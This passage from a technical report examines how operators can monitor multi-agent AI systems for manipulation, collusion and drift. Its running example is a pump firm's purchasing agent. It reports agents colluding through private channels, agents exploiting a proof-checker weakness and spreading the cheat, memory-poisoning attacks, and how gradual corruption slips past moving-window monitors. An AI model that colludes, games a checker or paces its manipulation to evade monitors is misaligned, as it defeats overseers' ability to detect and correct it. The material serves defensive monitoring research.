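With one manipulated agent among eight, the gap is three-quarters of a − b. With three, it is a quarter. With four it is zero, and with five it is negative, so the three honest agents have the highest anomaly scores. A detector that flags three agents would then cut off all the honest ones and leave the five manipulated agents to vote. The trained networks behave less simply but still have this problem, because they also score each agent relative to the group.

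Manipulation can reach a majority of agents quickly. Miao and colleagues ran a group of agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in a random network without a defence. The attack success rate, which Pan and colleagues define as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, was 40.7 per cent after the first round, 63.0 after the second and 75.3 after the third. Two defences, BlindGuard and G-Safeguard, held the third-round rate to 46.0 and 21.0 per cent respectively, but both were running from the start. If an operator starts comparing agents with their peers only after noticing a problem, most of those peers may already have been manipulated. Agents can also spread misconduct by example alone, as in Check Point's test with the forbidden folder.

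If all eight agents change together, comparing them with each other won't reveal the shift, and only a record of the whole system over time can. SAIGuard depends less on the current majority because its threshold comes from earlier clean runs. It therefore has the weaknesses of any baseline built from past behaviour, including the need to know that those runs were clean.

### Collusion

Compromised agents that work together can cause trouble even when they are in the minority. Miao and colleagues tested a case in which one attacker drew attention to itself while the others stayed close to the conversation. In chain, star and random layouts, the attack success rate after three rounds was 17 to 19 per cent with BlindGuard and 31 to 36 per cent without a defence. But BlindGuard could flag exactly as many agents as there were attackers, so flagging the conspicuous one still left enough flags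 for the others.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, study *collusion*, in which some members of a cooperating team pursue a goal of their own at the team's expense. Their agents assign software jobs, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings. The rewards are known exactly, so the auditors can calculate each agent's *regret*, the reward it gave up by not choosing its best action given what the others did. They then compare the suspected group, or coalition, with everyone else:

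coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the coalition

A language model separately rates the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

In the main test, two agents received a private channel. When they also had instructions to maximise their joint reward, the coalition's advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, and the message rating rose by at least one point in 15. Without such instructions, the advantage rose in 11 models, but the message rating rose by at least one point in only two. Nakamura and colleagues see this second result as a sign of hidden collusion. The evidence is weak, since 11 or more rises out of 19 would occur about a third of the time if each model were equally likely to go up or down. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the private channel also let the pair communicate more, which might have helped them without any intent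 to collude.

The audit's more useful finding for monitoring is that agents' messages can differ from their actions. Some agents wrote plans to collude but then acted normally, so a monitor that reads only messages would raise an alarm over a plan that was never carried out. It could also miss a coalition whose messages look innocent.

Overall results are not a reliable guide either. In the hospital task, some coalitions had instructions to benefit themselves while keeping the total reward unchanged. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies, total performance stayed near normal and the coalition usually benefited. The pump firm should probably watch an agent that controls payments more closely than one that only summarises offers.

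Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly. To use their measure of advantage, an auditor must know which agents belong to the coalition and what the best outcome would have been. An operator could use the measure to test a team of agents before deployment, but would need to identify a suspected coalition before using it on a live system.

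### The honest specialist

An honest agent may differ from its peers because it knows more or works differently. Miao and colleagues examined a case in which agents calculated the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard flagged honest agents that used an unusual format for the calculation or added their own assumption. It missed attackers that stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts.

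This is a serious weakness for the pump firm. Suppose seven of its eight agents accept the supplier's claim to hold a safety certificate, and the eighth checks the certifier's register and finds no certificate. The eighth agent's reply differs most from the others, so it gets the highest anomaly score. The detector then removes the only correct warning, and the remaining seven agents vote unanimously for the supplier.

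The firm could reduce this risk by comparing agents only with others that have the same role and sources, but it may have just one agent that consults the register. A description of the role, as in SentinelAgent, would at least show that consulting the register is part of that agent's job. The firm could also treat a high score as a reason to check the agent's evidence before cutting it off.

### Agents that report one another

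Peers can also act as detectors. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. The agents shared a message board, private messages and a library of accepted proofs, and were told not to cheat. After the group had solved 37 problems correctly, one agent found a weakness in the program that checked the proofs. The exploit spread over about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim all 34 remaining problems.

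About 9 per cent of the agents became exploiters, and another 5 per cent followed the rules at first but later joined them. About 24 per cent became whistleblowers, and 62 per cent never became aware of the exploit. Nobody had told the whistleblowers to look for cheating. They examined suspicious proofs, warned others, filed bug reports and proposed fixes. One confirmed the weakness by testing it independently, which is stronger evidence than a reply that only looks unusual.

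The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats but couldn't stop them. They had no power to remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block another agent, and nobody monitored the complaints channel in real time. The first accepted answer closed a problem for good, so agents that kept working honestly lost their chance to solve it. Kumari gives no figure for false accusations, which an operator would need before letting agents block one another.

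The damage in this case occurred even though about 86 per cent of the agents never cheated. That honest majority would still have provided a sound baseline for comparing agents with one another. But after the 37th problem, every accepted proof relied on the exploit, so a monitor that used recently accepted proofs as its baseline would have learned to treat the exploit as normal.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an honest agent's warning worked if it came before the system accepted a cheat but largely failed afterwards. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since many agents that saw a rejected cheat in the shared record still cheated. A single line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying. An operator who relies on peers to report misconduct therefore needs someone who reads the reports promptly and has the authority to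 reverse a result.

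## False alarms and what operators do with an alarm

When manipulation is rare, even a monitor that does well in tests can raise dozens of false alarms for each correct one. The operator has to set the monitor's threshold and decide how to respond to each alarm, knowing that the alarm is probably false.

### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Out of N sessions, bN involve manipulation, and a share d of those raise an alarm, which makes bdN correct alarms. The other (1 − b)N sessions are normal, but a share f of them also raise an alarm, which makes (1 − b)fN false ones. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

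precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

People often look at f and forget b, which is called the *base-rate fallacy*. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious commands, illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. Even if the test finds everyone who is ill, it flags about 100 healthy people for each sick person, so someone who tests positive has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

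The example comes from Stefan Axelsson, who brought this reasoning to computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he warned that the necessary rate might in some cases be too low to achieve. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, recalls that the data-mining detectors of that time failed in practice because they couldn't get below about one false alarm per thousand normal events.

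Erbacher also points out that Axelsson's false alarm rate is the false positive rate, f in the formula. Some writers use similar terms for the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus precision. In the disease example f is 1 per cent, but 99 per cent of the positive results are false, so it matters which of the two a published figure refers to.

### An example with 10,000 purchases

In the procurement test of Liu and colleagues, where about half the traces were abnormal, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 93 per cent, a detection rate of 0.933 and a calculated false alarm rate of about 0.07. Suppose the pump firm has a monitor with the same two rates, and sellers manipulate 10 of its agent's 10,000 purchases, so that b is 0.001:

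correct alarms = 10 × 0.933 ≈ 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.07 ≈ 699

precision = 9.33 / (9.33 + 699.3) ≈ 1.3%

The monitor works as well as it did in the test. An alarm still raises the probability of manipulation about 13-fold, but only from 0.1 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

Half the alarms are correct when bd = (1 − b)f, so the firm would need a false alarm rate of:

f = bd / (1 − b) = 0.001 × 0.933 / 0.999 ≈ 0.00093

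That is one false alarm in about 1,070 normal purchases, a rate 75 times lower than the monitor's. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n normal purchases, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. To confirm a rate this low, the firm would therefore need about 3,200 normal purchases without a false alarm, more than ten times as many normal traces as the procurement test seems to have used.

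The table repeats the calculation for three of the models that Liu and colleagues tried, at three assumed base rates.

| Model in TraceAegis | Detection rate | False alarm rate (calculated) | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 100 | Precision at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 86.3% | 1% | 8% | 47% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.3% | 7% | 1.3% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.3% | 22% | 0.3% | 3% | 27% |

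At these base rates, Gemini's low false alarm rate matters far more than DeepSeek's higher detection rate. But Gemini's 1 per cent rate is based on three false alarms in 300 traces, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. Its precision at the lowest base rate could then be from about 3 to 29 per cent.

All these base rates are assumptions. In Lei and colleagues' simulated market, sellers misrepresented their goods in about 13 per cent of sales under one set of rules and 3 per cent under another. If each of those sales counts as manipulation, the DeepSeek figures would give the same monitor a precision of 66 per cent under the first set of rules and 29 per cent under the second.

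The firm can't work out its base rate from the number of alarms either. In the 10,000 purchases, 7.09 per cent raise an alarm, barely more than the 7 per cent it would expect with no manipulation. If the false alarm rate were actually 7.1 per cent, the same count would imply a negative number of manipulated purchases. The firm could check a random sample by hand, including purchases that raised no alarm, but if one purchase in 1,000 is manipulated, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about one.

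### Why normal work looks suspicious

Some legitimate tasks require the same steps as an attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines an attack that plants a false rule in an agent's long-term memory about where to send certain emails. In a later session, the agent looks up the rule and sends an email to the attacker's address. Leong's detector uses only which tools the agent called, in what order and how often. It caught 98 per cent of successful attacks, mainly by detecting that the agent had looked something up in memory before sending an email.

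Leong then tested the detector on 4,160 honest sessions with 13 models. Each agent had to email a status update to its own team, and its memory held up to five harmless facts, such as meeting times and deadlines. The detector flagged every session in which the agent looked up a fact before sending, and none of the others. The false alarm rate was 24.7 per cent when the instructions made the lookup optional and 57.6 per cent when they made it mandatory. If 1 per cent of sessions were under attack, the lower rate would mean about 25 false alarms for each correct one, a precision of 3.85 per cent.

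The false-alarm rate for individual models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. It was between 76 and 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to consult their memory before writing the email, and zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which wrote it without looking anything up. An operator who chose a model because it checks facts would therefore get more false alarms. Whether a model checks also depends on its tools. When GPT-4.1 could search its memory instead of having to look up a fact by its exact name, it searched before writing in 33 of 40 honest sessions.

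Raising an alarm only when the email goes outside the organisation can still produce many false alarms. It would have removed all of them in the main test, but only because every email there went to a colleague. Leong gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 200 honest tasks that involved writing to a client, supplier or auditor. The agents sent the email in 129 of these sessions, and the combined rule flagged 58 of those, or 45 per cent. An earlier version of the paper recommended using the detector as a first filter and then checking the recipient, but Leong has withdrawn that advice. The rule would do no better at the pump firm, whose agent looks up sellers' details and writes to them all day.

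A monitor trained mostly on attacks can also flag almost everything as suspicious. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to recognise attacks in traces. Del Rosario estimates that about 90 per cent of the training data concerned attacks. The model then had to label 30 traces, half of them honest, as benign, suspicious or malicious.

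It labelled 10 of the 15 honest traces malicious, a false alarm rate of 66.7 per cent, and the other five suspicious. It labelled nine of the 15 attacks malicious and six suspicious, so it cleared none of the 30 traces. Because it labelled honest traces malicious slightly more often than attacks, a "malicious" label was no evidence of an attack in this test. With only 15 honest traces, the underlying false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 88 per cent.

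The model mistook ordinary work for attacks. One sequence queried a database, produced a PDF report and emailed it, and the model classified this as data theft. It classified a routine check of disk space as an attempt to exhaust the system's resources. Rewording the model's instructions did not solve the problem, which Del Rosario attributes to the shortage of benign traces in training. The same model scored 74 per cent on a multiple-choice security test, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can judge traces well.

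### Precision on test sets full of failures

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives figures showing how much a test set can overstate a monitor's performance. The paper's monitor looks for runs in which a customer-service agent failed without any error message, mostly by giving up early. These failures are not manipulation, but precision is calculated the same way for both.

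Naagarajan and Streif's test set had 660 runs, of which 596 failed and 64 succeeded. At a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, they put the monitor's precision at 25 per cent if 5 per cent of runs fail and at 6 per cent if 1 per cent do. Both figures imply a detection rate of about 63 per cent. The same rates would give a precision of about 98 per cent in a test set where 90 per cent of runs fail, but flagging every run in that set would already give a precision of 90 per cent.

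Their way of setting the threshold would suit an operator with no examples of manipulation. The monitor scores a set of runs known to be successful, and the operator picks the share of them, α, that it is willing to flag:

threshold = the score that a share α of trusted runs exceed

If future normal runs resemble the trusted ones, α is the false alarm rate. But 64 trusted runs are far too few to set α at one in a thousand, because the threshold would depend entirely on the most unusual run.

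The pump firm would also have trouble reproducing the monitor's best results, which rely on the model's internal activations. A version that uses only text reached an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.547, close to chance, when an open model did. A seller that switches its agent to a different model could therefore change how well the firm's monitor works. Naagarajan and Streif also asked a language model to judge whether each run had succeeded, and it labelled 99 per cent of the runs failures.

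They conclude that a monitor like theirs should rank runs for people to review, not replace the review.

### Sorting alarms with few labels

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that starting with the highest scores works poorly when an operator has more alarms than it can check. They examined 510 alarms from existing safety monitors on two benchmark datasets. Depending on the monitor and dataset, 39.4 to 57.9 per cent of the alarms concerned safe runs. They call this a high false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that are false, so it can't be used as f in the precision formula. False and correct alarms often had similar scores, and no threshold separated them cleanly. DriftNet had a similar problem, since most of its false alarms had near-certain scores.

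Yan and colleagues instead train a second model to sort the alarms. They use *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which a model learns from confirmed examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both classes. The confirmed examples here are runs that raised no alarm and that someone has checked are safe, and nobody has to label the alarms in advance.

The confirmed runs are a biased sample because the monitor accepted them, whereas it rejected the safe runs among the alarms. A model that treated every alarm as unsafe would learn to repeat the monitor's mistakes. To avoid this, the method shifts the confirmed runs' numerical representations towards the boundary between runs that raise alarms and runs that don't. During training, it also puts less pressure on the model to rank an alarm as unsafe if it could plausibly be false. Several models trained this way can still produce different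 rankings, so a final model learns from their median ranking. A last step adjusts the order using similarities among the runs.

When reviewers could check only 5 per cent of the alarms, this method found 33.3 per cent more false alarms than the best competing method. If the test used the same 510 alarms, reviewers could check about 26, so the method would have found at most six or seven more false alarms. Its average precision across possible cutoffs was 0.64, so correct alarms were still mixed in with the false ones near the top of the list.

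The method lists the alarms most likely to be false first, without removing any. That order helps an operator who wants to clear a backlog or learn which normal tasks set off false alarms. The pump firm would more likely start at the bottom of the list, to find manipulated orders before it pays for them, but the reported gains are in finding false alarms.

### Setting the threshold

A low precision doesn't make a monitor worthless. Suppose a response to an alarm costs K, including the interruption and the reviewer's time, and prevents a loss of L if the purchase really was manipulated. If p is the probability of manipulation given the alarm, the response is worthwhile when:

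pL > K, or p > K / L

If it costs the pump firm $15 to have an employee check an order, and a manipulated order loses it $600 on average, the threshold for p is 2.5 per cent. The alarms in the example are below it, at 1.3 per cent. Checking all 709 would cost about $10,600 and save about $5,600. If the average loss were $3,000, the same checks would save $28,000. The firm could therefore use a more sensitive setting for large orders than for small ones.

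The rule applies to each alarm separately. Even if the average alarm is worth checking, those just above the threshold may not be, in which case the firm would do better to raise the threshold. Raising it only helps if higher scores mean a higher probability of manipulation, which was hardly true of the monitors that Yan and colleagues examined.

Reviewers' time can also limit the acceptable false alarm rate. At ten minutes each, 709 alarms take 118 hours to review. If an employee has one hour a week for reviews and the agent makes 200 purchases a week, the firm can check six alarms a week, so the false alarm rate can be at most 3 per cent. The useful figure is then the detection rate at that number of alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measures performance this way for company security teams. A complete system with a final Gemini stage kept 61 per cent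 of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day in three test environments, and 57 per cent in three new ones. In that system, a fixed policy determines which alarms the language model may close.

Security researchers disagree about how many false alarms to accept. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* recommends accepting more and having analysts sift through them, because stricter settings may miss real attacks. This assumes there are enough analysts and they stay attentive. Yan and colleagues cite research showing that repeated false warnings make people less willing to respond. If the pump firm's reviewer becomes careless after hundreds of false alarms and catches only half of the real cases, nine correct alarms stop fewer than five manipulated orders. A stricter monitor that raised only six correct alarms might protect the firm better.

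*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes *waiting-time policies* for deciding when to respond. The pump firm could apply a simple version by waiting to see whether the same seller sets off more alarms. Suppose one seller in 1,000 manipulates the agent in every sale, and the detector's errors in different sales are independent. With the rates from the example, the probability that a seller is manipulating the agent is 1.3 per cent after one alarm, 15 per cent after two alarms in two sales and 70 per cent after three in three.

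If the seller is dishonest, the firm will place two more manipulated orders while it waits. False alarms are also unlikely to be independent of each other. Leong's detector flagged the same honest habit every time, so a second alarm of that kind would add no evidence. An honest seller who writes offers in an unusual way could likewise trigger an alarm at every sale.

### What to do about an alarm

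K differs between responses, so each response has its own threshold. Making a note of an alarm costs almost nothing, while shutting down the agent can stop the firm's purchasing altogether. The pump firm might use a scale like this:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm and keep the trace | Storage | Every alarm |
| Replay the decision | Model fees and a short delay | Every alarm about an order |
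| Hold the payment | A later delivery, perhaps a lost offer | While a replay or a person's check is under way |
| Ask a person | About ten minutes of an employee's time | The replay shows that the seller's text changed the choice |
| Isolate the agent | Employees must do all the purchasing | Strong evidence that the agent is following an outsider's instructions |

The log also has to include memories the agent didn't ask for, because in some systems the surrounding software inserts them into the prompt without a tool call. In Leong's tests with GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 successful attacks in which the agent looked up the planted rule itself, but none of the 57 in which the software inserted it. Leong notes that OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, already has record types for such retrievals.

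A replay can reduce the number of alarms that reach a person. Suppose it shows that the seller's text changed the choice in 90 per cent of manipulated orders and 20 per cent of falsely flagged ones. Then 148 of the 709 alarms go to a person, and about eight of those are correct. Precision rises to 5.7 per cent, above the 2.5 per cent at which a $15 check pays for itself. However, honest text about stock or delivery dates also changes choices. If it did so in 60 per cent of the falsely flagged orders, precision would be only 2 per cent and the checks would again cost more than they save.

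Holding the payment only works if the monitor raises its alarm before the agent pays. Zavrak's detector analyses a session after the last tool call, which suits an audit but is too late to stop a transfer. The firm could run the monitor when the agent calls the payment tool and let the agent continue with other orders while the payment is on hold. For shaft seals that must arrive by Friday, an hour's hold on Tuesday probably does no harm, but a hold over a weekend might.

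A reviewer can work faster with a specific question. Checking whether a certificate appears in the certifier's register takes a few minutes and gives a clear answer, but a reviewer asked whether a trace looks normal may only be able to guess. If the replay identifies the claim that changed the agent's choice, the reviewer can be asked to check that claim.

The security organisation OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* recommends behavioural detection for attacks that involve several agents, according to Del Rosario, who is affiliated with OWASP. Cloud providers give more detailed instructions for the response. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, advises setting measurements and thresholds separately for each agent. A customer-support agent might need a limit on outgoing emails, and a coding agent one on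 the commands it runs. AWS warns that generic thresholds lead to false alarms or missed detections.

When an anomaly exceeds a set level of severity, AWS recommends an automatic sequence:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators.
2. Revoke its credentials by denying it all permissions.
3. Notify the systems that depend on it, so that they switch to a safe fallback.

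The order matters because a shutdown could destroy evidence in the agent's memory. Stopping the program without revoking its credentials would also let someone restart it with the same permissions. AWS recommends that several people approve the agent's return to service and that the operator test the whole procedure every quarter.

AWS doesn't say what false alarm rate would justify automatic isolation. If the pump firm's agent makes 40 purchases a day, isolating it at every alarm would shut it down almost three times a day at the alarm rate in the earlier example. Automatic isolation therefore needs a narrow trigger, such as a payment to an account that appears in no order, rather than a general anomaly score. For less certain signs, AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* suggests a milder response. The operator keeps baselines for traffic between agents, such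 as message rates and errors per pair of agents, and investigates departures from them under a written plan. Both documents recommend Amazon's own products for most of these steps, but an operator could use other tools.

The operator should record how each alarm ended, including those it dismissed. It can then measure precision directly and see which normal tasks keep causing alarms. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend keeping alarms in the audit trail because someone could otherwise use a cheap monitor to find failed runs and quietly discard them.

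## Baselines that go out of date, and slow manipulation

If the pump firm records the outcome of each alarm, it may find that false alarms become more common over the months even though sellers behave as they always have. The purchasing agent's behaviour has changed, but the baseline still describes its old behaviour. The firm can update the baseline from recent purchases, but if someone has been gradually manipulating the agent, the updated baseline will count the manipulated behaviour as normal.

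### Why normal behaviour changes

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents after an update, defines an agent by its prompt, tools, language model and the control logic that links its steps. A change to any of these can change how the agent behaves. The operator makes most such changes itself and knows when it made them, but the model is often an exception. In Bhardwaj's illustrative example, a customer-support agent sends 93 per cent of tickets to the right place on Monday and 71 per cent on Wednesday, because the provider has updated the model without telling anyone. Any firm that rents its model could have this problem.

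An agent's memory changes with every task it stores. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes *MemoryGraft*, which demonstrates an attack that plants false records of successful work for the agent to retrieve and imitate later. It also describes MemEvoBench, which tests how memories go wrong through planted entries, noisy tool results and biased feedback. If something in an agent's memory has changed what it buys, the cause may therefore be an attacker or just a faulty tool.

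The market changes too. In a shortage of shaft seals, the purchasing agent might have to contact nine sellers instead of four and pay a fifth more, and both would look abnormal compared with last spring's orders. A change in the other agents can also make a monitor less reliable, as happened with Naagarajan and Streif's. *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* (Donmez, 2026) reports on a simulation in which ten agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in a world with no other models, while Claude agents in a world of mixed models took part in theft and coercion. A baseline from tests among copies of one model may not predict behaviour well in an open marketplace.

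### Testing a planned update

Before the pump firm switches to a new model, it can run the old and new versions on the same staged purchases and compare how often each succeeds. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real fall. A standard calculation gives the same number if the old version's success rate is known to be 90 per cent. If the firm has to estimate both rates from test runs, it needs about 217 runs of each version.

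With 50 scenarios and 100 runs of each, the firm would have to run the agent 5,000 times. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

AgentAssay reduces the number of runs in two main ways. One is *sequential testing*, a method developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, in which the tester reviews the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the firm wants to know whether its success rate has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent. A failure is twice as likely at the lower rate (20 per cent against 10), so each failure doubles the odds of a fall. Each success multiplies them by 80/90, or 0.89. With the error rates above, the firm would conclude that performance had fallen once the product of these multipliers reached 18, and that it had not once the product dropped below about 0.105. Five failures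 in a row at the start would be enough for the first conclusion, and 20 successes in a row for the second. If the budget runs out before either limit is reached, AgentAssay reports "inconclusive" rather than a pass or a fail.

Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing needed 78 per cent fewer runs in all three test scenarios. But in the paper's introduction, Bhardwaj assumes a saving of only about 50 per cent, so an operator should probably not count on 78 per cent.

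The other way is to get more information from each run. AgentAssay condenses every trace into a *behavioural fingerprint*, a short list of numbers that describes how the agent worked, including its use of tools and the structure of its output. It compares the fingerprints of the two versions with Hotelling's T² test:

T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × dᵀS⁻¹d

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs of each version, d is the difference between their average fingerprints, and S describes how much the measurements vary between runs and how they vary together. A difference counts for more if that measurement normally varies little between runs. For example, a firm might run each version 20 times and measure only the number of sellers contacted. If the old version contacts five on average, the new one contacts four, and the standard deviation is 1, then T² is (400/40) × 1² = 10. Chance alone would produce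 a value at least that high about 0.3 per cent of the time.

Success rates can hide a change like this, which may explain why fingerprints detected 86 per cent of changes in a test by Bhardwaj where pass-or-fail results detected none. The evaluation covered five models and 7,605 runs for $227, or about three cents a run, so its tasks must have been far simpler than those in the $5 to $15 runs that motivate the method.

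T² measures only whether behaviour has changed, and contacting fewer sellers could be an improvement or a weakness that a seller might exploit. If the firm accepts the new version, it should build a new baseline for it instead of letting the old one adjust. The comparison also requires the old version to be available. For unannounced updates, the firm can run the same staged purchases every week and keep the fingerprints.

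### Reducing a group of agents to one number

Between planned updates, an operator needs a monitor that can run continuously. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts a method that Walter Shewhart developed for factories and set out in a 1931 book. A factory measures a product at regular intervals and investigates when a measurement falls outside its usual range. The adapted method measures a whole group of agents, such as the eight that assess suppliers for the pump firm, and assumes that the monitor can question every agent directly.

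1. At each time step, the monitor puts the same M questions to every agent, converts the answers into embeddings, and averages repeated answers to the same question. The result for each agent is a table of numbers, X.
2. It calculates the distance between every two tables, including those of one agent at different times:

 D = ‖X − X′‖ / M

3. It places every agent at every time step on a line, so that the gaps between the points match these distances as closely as possible.
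4. It compares the agents' positions at each time step with their positions at every other, and uses those differences to place the time steps on a line of their own.

The position of time step t on this last line is a single number, S_t, that describes the state of the group. The monitor takes the values of S in the reference window, calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and raises an alarm if S_t falls outside the range:

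μ − kσ to μ + kσ

The operator chooses k. If the values of S are independent and normally distributed, k = 3 and a window of 200 steps give a false alarm rate of about 0.3 per cent. With a window of ten steps, the rate rises to about 1.9 per cent, because ten values give a poor estimate of the normal range.

S does not show which agent changed. Helm and colleagues suggest a separate chart for each agent, but more charts produce more false alarms, as with the pump firm's separate baselines for 300 sellers.

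### Fixed and moving windows in a simulation

A *fixed window* always uses the same early period as its reference, while a *moving window* uses the most recent steps. Helm and colleagues compared the two in a simulation with five agents, all based on GPT-4o-mini, and 50 questions. The answers to 40 questions never changed. Each of the other ten had a 4 per cent chance of getting a new answer at every step, so an answer lasted 25 steps on average.

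Each agent started with a different share of the answers in its memory. At every step, it picked another agent, asked it five questions and stored what it learned. To answer a question, it retrieved the three most relevant entries from its memory, favouring recent ones.

An operator could avoid much of the drift by stopping agents from replacing old answers. Helm and colleagues tried this, and the state of the group soon settled at a fixed point, which would be easy to monitor. But the agents' accuracy on the ten changing questions fell to about 20 per cent, no better than chance. Agents that kept learning did much better on these questions, but their group's state kept moving.

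For the learning agents, a fixed window covering steps 100 to 300 caused repeated alarms later, although nobody had interfered. With a moving window of 200 steps, the group stayed mostly within its limits.

Helm and colleagues then corrupted one of the five agents. From step 400, it sometimes answered other agents' questions with a meaningless marker phrase, and the probability of this rose to 75 per cent. When the rise took ten steps, the moving window raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved with the group and the chart raised few alarms. The honest agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the abrupt corruption but partly recovered. After the gradual corruption, it declined slowly and settled at a lower level, so the attack that was harder to detect also did more lasting damage.

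To test how reliable this was, they ran 100 repetitions each with no corruption, with corruption rising over 100 steps, and with corruption rising over 800. Using a language model for all of these would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple rule. An honest agent returned the stored answer or said it didn't know, and passed on a corrupted answer 80 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o-mini had. The faster rise produced clear peaks in the share of repetitions with an alarm, whether k was 2, 3 or 5. The slower rise produced fewer alarms for every k, and with k = 5 the results were almost indistinguishable from those with no corruption.

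These charts would not work as live monitors in this form. The method places all the time steps on the line together, so each position also depends on later data. For live use, Helm and colleagues propose fixing the positions with data from a reference period, but a manipulator already active during that period could influence every later measurement.

### Why slow changes disappear

Suppose manipulation raises the monitored number by 0.005 standard deviations at every step. The average of the previous 200 steps lags about 100 steps behind the present, so the gap between the current value and that average is:

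100.5 × 0.005 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations

The gap stays at 0.5 for as long as the rise continues, well below a limit of 3. After 1,000 steps, the number has risen by 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 standard deviations. By then, a fixed window would raise an alarm at about 98 per cent of steps.

The slow rise does slightly increase the number of alarms on the moving chart. With a window of 200 steps and k = 3, the chart produces about three false alarms in 1,000 steps under normal conditions, and about five alarms during the rise. An operator couldn't tell those two counts apart, since chance alone could easily produce five.

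A moving chart also stops detecting an abrupt change after a short burst of alarms. If the number jumps by 5 standard deviations, the chart raises an alarm at the first step about 98 per cent of the time. As the new values enter the window, they pull up the average and, because they differ so much from the old ones, widen the limits. After 20 steps, the chance of an alarm is down to about 18 per cent per step. After 200 steps, the window contains only new values and the chart is back to its ordinary false alarm rate. An operator should therefore stop updating the window when an alarm goes off, until someone has found the cause.

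Helm and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

- Under normal conditions, the monitored values are independent and always follow the same distribution.
- Extreme values are very rare under that distribution.
- Up to some limit, the group's state moves in proportion to the expected number of corrupted answers.
- The size of this movement becomes more predictable as the number of corrupted agents grows.
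- At each step, the effect on the monitored number becomes smaller as corrupted answers become rarer.

If these conditions hold and enough agents are corrupted, some gradual course of corruption will very probably shift the group's state by a given amount while keeping the alarm rate as close as desired to the ordinary false alarm rate. The system limits how large the shift can be, so the theorem doesn't imply that a patient manipulator can move the group to any state it chooses.

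The first assumption doesn't fit the setting well. If normal values always followed the same distribution, a fixed window would work and nobody would need a moving one. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption didn't hold in practice or in their simulation, and think they could prove the result under weaker conditions. They also state the last three assumptions without deriving them from how agents behave. The chart misses slow changes mainly because the moving average lags, and that lag doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

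A larger group gave little protection in further simulations without a language model. Helm and colleagues placed 100 corrupted agents among 100,000. Each agent was in contact with about 1,000 others on average, and 500 questions were in circulation. By the end, 57 per cent of the honest agents had the marker phrase in their memories, and the chart raised alarms only 0.65 times as often as in matching runs without corruption. Such ratios are imprecise because several rest on a handful of alarms. With ten corrupted agents and about nine contacts per agent, only 1 per cent of the honest agents stored the phrase. The spread depended much more on the share of corrupted agents and the number of contacts per agent than on the size of the group.

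### Cumulative sums, and whether any monitor can escape

A chart that judges each value separately ignores a long series of values that are all slightly too high. The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such deviations:

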